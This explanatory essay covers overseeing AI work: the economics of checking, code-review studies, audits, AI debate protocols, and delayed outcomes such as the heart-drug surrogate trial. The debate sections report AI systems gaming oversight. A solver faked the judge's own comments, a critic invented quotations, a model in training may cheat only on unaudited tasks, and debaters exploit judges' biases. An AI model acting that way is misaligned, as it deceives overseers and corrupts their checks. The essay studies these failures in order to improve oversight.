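If a task takes a person 120 minutes, writing instructions takes 10, and the AI's answer is acceptable 70% of the time, delegation avoids an average of 84 minutes of work. Checking must therefore take less than 74 minutes for delegation to save time. With a 30-minute check, delegation takes 76 minutes on average, including the time the person spends doing the task when the answer is unacceptable, and saves 44. If only 30% of answers are acceptable, the check must take less than 26 minutes.

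Retrying does not change the threshold. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who repeats the request until an answer passes spends (g + v)/p on average, which is below h under exactly the same condition. Above the threshold, retrying only adds to the loss. In practice, a model that failed once is more likely to fail again on the same task, so the formula makes retrying look better than it is.

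### Checks that miss errors

The rule assumes that the check catches every unacceptable answer. Let c be the share it catches, and L the cost of an error that gets through, also measured in minutes. A caught error costs h, because the person then does the task, and a missed one costs L. The expected cost of delegating is

g + v + (1 − p)[c × h + (1 − c) × L].

The table applies this formula to the same task, which takes 120 minutes to do by hand, under three ways of checking.

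| Cost of a missed error | No check | 20-minute check that catches 80% | 60-minute check that catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28 min | 62 min | 106 min |
| 8 hours | 154 min | 88 min | 106 min |
| 40 hours | 730 min | 203 min | 106 min |

A time sheet would show 10 minutes for unchecked delegation in every row of the table, because it leaves out the harm from missed errors. The table also assumes that the person's own work is always right. If the person makes mistakes too, delegation compares somewhat better.

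In "vibe coding", a programmer describes what a program should do and accepts the model's code without reading it. Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that scientists who delegate to AI agents can't adopt this habit, because a false research claim can mislead a whole field, whereas a faulty prototype wastes an afternoon.

The person who skips the check often doesn't bear the full loss from an error. Suppose that person bears a tenth of it and customers or colleagues bear the rest. The best choice for that person then changes from the 20-minute check to no check in the 8-hour row, and from the full check to the 20-minute check in the 40-hour row.

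### An economy that cannot afford to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this incentive. They compare each task's cost to automate with a human wage w, and its cost to verify with a budget B, the most anyone will pay to have the result checked. These two comparisons sort tasks into four regimes.

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
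|---|---|---|
| **Automating costs less than w** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Automating costs more than w** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Their formula for the cost of expert checking is

cost to verify = w × t / S,

where t is the *feedback latency*, the time until the outcome reveals whether the work was right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, S is 10 and the budget is $500. The firm can then afford to check any task whose outcome appears within 50 hours. If S falls to 5, the limit falls to 25 hours. More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper, since an expert whose experience is 50% greater but whose wage is twice as high costs a third more per check.

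In the model, automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, until it costs less than human labour on every task, but human experience limits how much people can check. People gain experience by doing routine work or practising in simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate d. Their stock of experience settles at (time on routine work + time on practice)/d. If people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and d is 0.1, the stock is 5. If automation halves the routine work, the stock falls to 3 and every check costs 67% more. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

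They conclude that unchecked deployment spreads because it is rational for each firm. A firm saves the wage, bets that its share of any failure will cost less than a check, and leaves the remaining risk to everyone else. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which output passes automated tests and meets targets but fails the purpose behind them.

The incentive is real, but several steps in the argument are assumptions. The core model takes the wage, the checking budget B and the growth of computing power as given, and it counts a task as automated whenever a machine is cheaper than a person. It therefore doesn't derive how firms would respond if customers stopped buying from those whose work failed. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* compares the problem to hiring builders or buying second-hand cars, where bad quality can drive out good because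 honest sellers struggle to prove themselves. Those markets still function, imperfectly, through reviews, trusted brands and the option to sue. Catalini and colleagues allow for this kind of pressure by having liability raise B, but the size of the runaway zone depends on how much it does so.

The checking formula also depends too much on delay. Checking a 40-claim report takes two hours even though every fact is already available, while a gardener may wait months for a seed to come up and then need only a glance. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by treating the wait as a period of liability, but an hour of waiting doesn't take up an hour of an expert's time.

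Part of the bottleneck comes from how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a unit test, it counts as execution, so human verification covers only what no one has automated yet. Better automatic checking can therefore shrink the bottleneck, but it never counts as verification.

The *measurability gap*, the paper's main measure of risk, can also be misleading. It is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. If half of all tasks are cheap to automate and only the other half are affordable to check, the gap is zero, although nobody can afford to check any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the tasks in the runaway zone, but their equation for how AI systems drift from human intentions uses the gap, so it would predict no drift in this case.

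### What reviewers do when there is too much to review

The best evidence so far on whether checking breaks down comes from software. Programmers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague or project maintainer can review before merging it into the main code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

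Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from company-wide trends, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and arrived at a more cautious estimate of 1.46. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new code projects, so it probably gained more than most would.

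The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

This fits the prediction that people will check less, but the study did not find the expected harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Perhaps many of the skipped reviews would have found nothing. But these measures can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain, whose effects may take years to appear, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop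 in quality.

Some public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

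Skipping review matters because code that passes its tests is often not good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68%. Even after adjusting for this strictness, the test-based scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, and roughly half of the passing AI patches would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

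The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments, so newer systems may do better. But the result shows that a developer who takes the test score as p will overestimate the benefit of delegation. In the 120-minute task, if p is really 35% rather than 70%, the longest worthwhile check falls from 74 minutes to 32. Maintainers' verdicts are also noisy, since they rejected almost a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted.

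Reviewers seem aware that passing tests isn't enough. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, 81 rated the AI version lower and 39 rated it higher.

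In practice, people are less consistent. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI pull requests that changed build code, the instructions for assembling a program. Developers merged 61.4% of them, usually without edits and as soon as the automated checks had passed. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of AI refactors, including some that triggered new security warnings, with no visible discussion of the warnings.

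Other maintainers save time by closing pull requests without reviewing them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of the submissions they had marked as AI slop without any comment or review, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that most rejected AI pull requests on security received no feedback or lapsed through inactivity. Closing code unread avoids the false accepts that can come from merging it unread, but it risks false rejects, and a contributor whose good patch is closed without comment has no way to learn what went wrong.

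### Random audits and penalties

A checker who can't review everything can review a random sample and penalise bad work. Suppose a supplier saves $200 on each job by skipping its own checks, and the customer audits a share a of jobs, chosen after delivery. If an audit detects the fault with probability d and the penalty is F, cutting corners doesn't pay when

a × d × F > 200.

With audits that detect 80% of faults, the penalty must exceed the following amounts.

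| Share of jobs audited | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $25,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 |
| 25% | $1,000 |
| 100% | $250 |

If an audit costs $60, checking 5% of jobs instead of all of them cuts the average cost from $60 per job to $3. Rarer audits need heavier penalties to deter cheating, but a penalty is limited by what the supplier can lose. If cheating saves a supplier $250 per job, auditing 5% of jobs requires a penalty of at least $5,000. If a small firm would go bankrupt after losing $1,000, the customer has to audit at least a quarter of its jobs. Heavy penalties also fall on honest suppliers when auditors make mistakes. At 5% auditing, a 2% rate of false findings costs an honest supplier only $5 per job on average, but the few suppliers wrongly found to have cheated each pay $5,000.

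Audits deter carelessness and measure how common faults are, but they catch few individual faults. If 30 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious flaw, auditing a random 5% will catch at most 1.5 of them on average. Such an audit isn't enough for work where one failure is disastrous.

An AI model can't be fined, though the company selling it can, so in reinforcement learning a low score serves as the penalty. If cheating gains a model one point and audits catch 4% of cheats, the penalty must exceed 25 points for cheating to lose points on average. Such rare, large penalties make training noisy, and a model that can tell which tasks will be audited may learn to cheat only on the others.

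### Choosing what to check

Random sampling ignores what reviewers already know about the risks. In the earlier formula, a check is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × c × (L − h) > v.

The left side is the chance that the answer is wrong and the check catches it, multiplied by the time saved by redoing the task instead of letting the error through. The 20-minute check catches 80% of errors on a 120-minute task. For a help page where 30% of answers are wrong and a missed error loses 150 minutes, the check saves about 7 minutes, which is less than the 20 it takes, so it isn't worth doing. For payment code where only 5% of answers are wrong but a missed error loses 100 hours, it saves about 235 minutes.

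This kind of triage requires knowing in advance which answers are risky. The economist Joshua Gans, whose model The Straits Times describes, compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. Developers mostly try to make the planks sturdier on average, but making the wobbly ones easier to identify would also help, because users could avoid them or test them first.

In practice, reviewers rely on rough signals that may mislead them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among pull requests written with AI, those from people who did not own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written by people alone. Newcomers probably know less about the project, so their work should get more attention. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without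 human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

### Evidence, liability and AI reviewers

A checker can also shift work to the producer by asking for evidence that is quick to check. A bug report takes seconds to confirm if it includes an input that crashes the program, and a factual claim is faster to check if it comes with an exact quotation from its source. Some programs can come with a proof that a machine checks. But the producer chooses which evidence to include, and quotations can't show that a review has left nothing out. Evidence also takes time to read. At a minute per quotation, the 40-claim report still takes 40 minutes to check.

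Liability addresses the incentive to pass risk to others. If a company must pay for the damage its AI system causes, the table of checking costs applies to it in full, and the longer check becomes worth buying. But courts or insurers must be able to trace the damage to the system, which is difficult when the damage appears years later or several suppliers contributed. Damages can also exceed what the company owns, which weakens liability just as it limits the penalty for a failed audit.

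AI reviewers cost much less than human ones, but their errors may overlap with those of the system they review. Suppose a first review misses 20% of faults. A second reviewer that also misses 20%, independently of the first, leaves 4% undetected. If its errors overlap with the first reviewer's, so that it misses 80% of the faults the first one missed, 16% remain. Catalini and colleagues model this by multiplying the rate at which AI systems drift from human intentions by a large "correlation penalty" whenever AI does the checking. They assume the size of the penalty without measuring it, and it should vary with how different the two systems are and what information each has. A reviewer that can run the program may catch mistakes that one reading only the code would miss, even if both use the same model.

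AI reviewers also create more to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments on pull requests, and someone has to decide which of those comments deserve a response.

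## Can a weaker judge check strong work by hearing AI systems argue about it?

A reviewer's comment saves work only if it is easier to check than the work it criticises. A reader can check the comment "the total on page 40 is wrong" by redoing one sum, but would have to go through the whole report to check "this report is unreliable". *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems to make specific, easily checked comments like the first, so that people could supervise work too hard for them to judge directly.

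### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning trains both systems to win. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

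In one example, a person asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objection and reply, without covering all the merits of each place, until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

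### Finding one wrong entry among 1,024

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 1,024 figures in a ledger. Alice's total is 51,200 and Bob's is 51,290. The judge would need 1,023 additions to work out the sum alone. Instead, the judge can ask each system for the subtotals of the first 512 figures and the last 512. Both give 25,000 for the first half. For the second half, Alice gives 26,200 and Bob gives 26,290. The judge checks that each system's subtotals add up to its total, sets aside the half they agree on, and asks both to split the other half again.

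If Alice and Bob give different totals, their subtotals for at least one half must also differ, so there is always a disputed half to follow. After ten steps, the dispute is about a single entry. Alice says that entry 700 is 40, Bob says it is 130, and the judge looks at the ledger. The whole check takes 20 additions and one look-up. For a ledger with about a million entries, it would take 40 additions and one look-up.

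The judge saves work only if the honest side knows the true subtotal at every step and the judge can look at a ledger at the end.

### What debate can do in theory

A judge who checks one answer and its certificate can settle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short certificates. Debate adds an opponent. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice can win on question q exactly when

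there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where H is the judge's rule and 1 means a win for Alice. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a judge whose own work stays within such a bound can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a similarly bounded amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most specialists believe it is larger, though no one has proved it.

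One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on turns. A proof would have to cover every possible reply, but if two perfect players play one game, a novice can settle the question by counting the score.

The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit with a million logic gates can compute the answer, inspecting about 23 bits is enough.

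The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of an opponent's computing power. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into four ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

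Bob has a one in four chance of picking the range that contains the false claim. Alice then splits that range into four, and after five rounds the chance that Bob's range still contains the false claim is one in 1,024. So Alice almost always wins, even though both systems can detect that the argument is wrong.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an *obfuscated argument* as one that both debaters know has a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it. The ledger was different because Bob could add up each half to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. An older remedy makes the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This prevents obfuscation but gives up the shortcut of examining only one branch.

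### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' new protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part and each combination of parts is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That part becomes the next claim to split, and a human judges the last one. Alice gains if it correctly calls the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger. It loses if it calls the direction wrongly. It also gets an opening reward if its answer fits Bob's first estimate.

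In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. This implies that Alice's argument fails but doesn't identify the false claim. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't expect to gain by challenging these probabilities. If it picks a claim at random and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero.

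For an honest Alice to win, it must be able to split a true claim into parts whose answers it can work out. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of a drug's trials show that it works. Overturning that majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable trials, so ρ is 4 however many trials there are. If an argument has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 5% doubt about each part can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

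Bob can therefore defeat a true but fragile argument by casting a little doubt on every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and its protection against false arguments does not require stability. The number of parts must also be small, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 4,096 for four parts and more than a billion for ten.

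An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The theorem describes the best strategies, but training may not find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model to play the two roles on reading comprehension questions, and the copies settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But some of their untrained estimators failed to give valid probabilities, so the model may have been too weak for the game.

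### Critics and solutions that are easy to check

A simpler scheme uses one system to answer and another, the *critic*, to point out faults. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which built and tested critics of code, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and explained each one. They then ranked the critiques and noted whether each was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. Tracking invented bugs and trivial complaints matters because a critic rewarded only for finding faults has an incentive to report them in correct work too.

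*Prover-verifier games* instead train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can reliably judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which used grade-school mathematics, found a tension between performance and readability. The lost accuracy is now known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check. This avoided the tax in its experiments. A faithful translator keeps the solver's mistakes but should make them easier to see.

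### When the judge lacks the text

Many early tests hid information from the judge. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake their values.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied this idea to questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Stronger judges reached 75.6% accuracy after debates, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge who could read the story.

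Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer has to argue for it unopposed. The advantage of debate also shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so much of the gain probably came from debaters finding the relevant lines. Finding those lines is useful when a document is too long to read, but the result doesn't show that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

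### When the judge lacks the skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested judges that were weaker than the debaters, including on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge. In *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, debate slightly outperformed consultancy, but only one of four judges did better with debate than unaided.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain such mixed results. The judges saw the whole problem, either a programming contest task or a visual puzzle, and a stronger model's answer. Adding a critic improved verdicts on three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. On those pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy.

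The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims, for instance by tracing an input that supposedly broke the program. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after seeing a critique. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

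People have less evidence for judging a claim when they can't test it themselves. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. In the basic condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Neither debater had a text that the judge couldn't see. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

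| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People in the basic debate condition also started well below those in consultancy, so part of their 16-point gain may be luck. Comparing final scores gives a more cautious estimate of about 9 points over consultancy. Even so, people who have read a debate do only modestly better than a coin toss. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing to what people had learned from reading it.

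Weak judges may do better when two AI systems work through their disagreement together instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this approach raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments measured the judge's verdicts without training the debaters. Training matters because a model rewarded for passing a check will find the check's errors, as happens with test suites. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

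Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, for example by writing comments made to look like the judge's own. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic that trained alongside the solver, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

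The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solver's answer. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

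Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* suggests that training the critic may not always be necessary. As a stand-in for training that takes less compute, it sampled many solutions and critiques for 28 questions and picked the ones that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but picking the most effective critiques brought almost no further gain. Letting the solver reply helped on programming tasks and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did not help in their preliminary runs, so whether the critic needs training may depend on how long training lasts.

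### What argument cannot supply

The ledger debate ends when the judge looks at entry 700. If the ledger had burned, the two systems could still narrow the dispute to that entry, but neither could show what the entry was. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss: debating whether it came up heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Debate reduces the work needed for a check that is already possible, but it can't produce evidence that neither side has.

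A debate about whether a diet prevents heart deaths can reveal that the volunteers in a study also exercised more, but it can't supply the result of a ten-year trial that nobody has run. For the patient who died in 1840 without records, one system can argue for typhoid and the other for cholera. The judge can rule out a disease that was not in the town that year, but beyond that, rewarding the winner mostly rewards arguing well. *Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers in the hope that the strong model will do better, relies on what the strong model has already learned, not on evidence shown to a judge.

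But arguments can improve judgment even when no step can be checked mechanically. In the holiday debate, Alice reminds the judge about the passport, and the judge can then decide using what they already know, without anyone proving anything. People often know relevant facts but fail to connect them, and an opponent has a reason to point them out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people's accuracy in judging factual claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read debates. The gain was almost the same for people who accepted the scientific consensus as for those who doubted it. When a single consultant argued against people's initial belief, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

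This is good evidence that debate can help people whose prior beliefs are wrong. But measuring accuracy required questions with known answers, and the debating models had probably learned about the underlying research in training. The results therefore show that debate can pass on knowledge experts already have, but not that it leads people to the truth on questions experts haven't settled.

Style also sways human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. Some versions gave one side jargon, fallacies, extra length or a framing that favoured early information. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so a live opponent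 who could point out the tricks might have reduced the effect. But they tried only four kinds of trick, and a model in training could discover many more.

Voting can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share. Irving warns that if people are systematically biased, debate may speed up judgments that are already wrong, however well the protocol works. One of his examples is automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists as an open problem whether an estimator could stop a prover from steering a debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong.

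## How can work be overseen when its result arrives years later?

A task is *delayed* when the fact that settles it will come to light, but too late to guide the decision or training step that needs it. Officials who must issue dietary advice this year can't use the death count from a ten-year diet trial that ends in 2036, and they can't work out the result by argument. An investor deciding which young company to fund for the next decade has the same problem, as does a developer who wants to train an AI system to make that choice.

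### Waiting, noise and credit

Waiting for a result makes checking more expensive and lets mistakes multiply. An investor who funds 20 companies a year has funded 200 before the first ten-year result arrives, and any flaw in the selection method has affected all of them. The result is also evidence about an old method. If an AI system picked the companies in 2026, its developer will probably have replaced it several times by 2036.

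Results are also *noisy*, because luck affects them. Suppose half of all advisers pick companies that succeed 60% of the time, and the other half pick companies that succeed 50% of the time. One success raises the chance that an adviser is in the better group from 50% to only about 55%.

Even when a result isn't luck, it may not show which earlier choice caused it. The investor chose the company, the price, a new manager in the third year and the date of sale, and one profit figure covers all four. A randomised trial solves part of this problem. Chance alone decides who gets the diet, so a large enough difference in deaths can be attributed to the diet. But the trial tests the diet as a whole, so it can't show whether the extra vegetables or the missing salt caused the difference.

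AI training has the same difficulty. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains AI agents to forecast real events and gives each run a single score based on the outcome. A run may include one useful search and several wasted ones, and all of them get the same score. Over many runs, useful searches should appear more often in the high-scoring ones, but identifying them this way takes more resolved events.

### How many results does it take?

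Suppose an adviser's picks succeed 60% of the time, while random picks would succeed 50% of the time. The usual statistical standards allow a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (5% *significance*) and require an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% *power*).

If the true success rate is p, the share of successes in n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 0.5/√n, and the observed share would be more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5 only 5% of the time. The adviser's share must therefore exceed 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n to count as evidence of skill.

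If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is 0.49/√n, and the observed share has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below 0.6. The smallest sufficient n puts that point exactly on the threshold:

0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.49/√n.

Rearranging gives √n = (0.98 + 0.41)/0.1 = 13.9, so n is about 190. If the true rate is 55%, the denominator halves and the number of cases needed roughly quadruples.

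| True success rate | Resolved cases needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

These figures hold only if the cases are independent, but a recession can make most of a year's investments fail together. If results within a year have a correlation of 0.1, an investor who funds 20 companies a year needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many cases. Telling 60% from 50% then takes about 560 investments, which is 28 years of investing, plus another ten years for the last results to arrive.

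Trials of rare outcomes need even more participants. If 3% of volunteers eating their usual food would die of heart disease within ten years, and the diet cuts this to 2.4%, a trial needs about 11,500 people in each group to meet the same standards.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Researchers often measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. Medical researchers call such a proxy a *surrogate endpoint*, and one well-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* recounts that hospitals began monitoring patients for these beats in the late 1960s, and that doctors treated them for two decades without evidence from trials that this helped.

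The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice. It recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Patients first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the proxy.

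The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The trial went on with moricizine in patients at higher risk, but this part also ended early, after too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

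Doctors could hardly have noticed the harm in ordinary practice. A doctor with 30 such patients would have expected about one death in ten months without the drugs and about two with them. The trial detected the harm partly because the effect was so large. If the drugs had raised deaths from 3% to 4%, detecting the increase would have taken about 5,300 patients in each group.

The result also covers only the kind of patient the trial enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to patients with other heart conditions for whom there was no direct evidence.

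### When is a surrogate valid?

The extra beats did predict death, so prediction alone doesn't make a surrogate valid. In a National Academies publication, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that a treatment which changes a correlated measure also helps the patient. The measure may not be part of how the disease does its damage. Extra beats could be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them wouldn't repair it. A drug can also do harm in some other way.

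*Informed decision‐making* describes a stricter standard that the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. A surrogate must predict the true outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of that outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once researchers know a patient's surrogate readings, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve their estimate of the risk. In the case of the heartbeat drugs, extra beats failed this last condition. If fewer extra beats had meant lower risk and the beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, patients on the drugs would have died less often.

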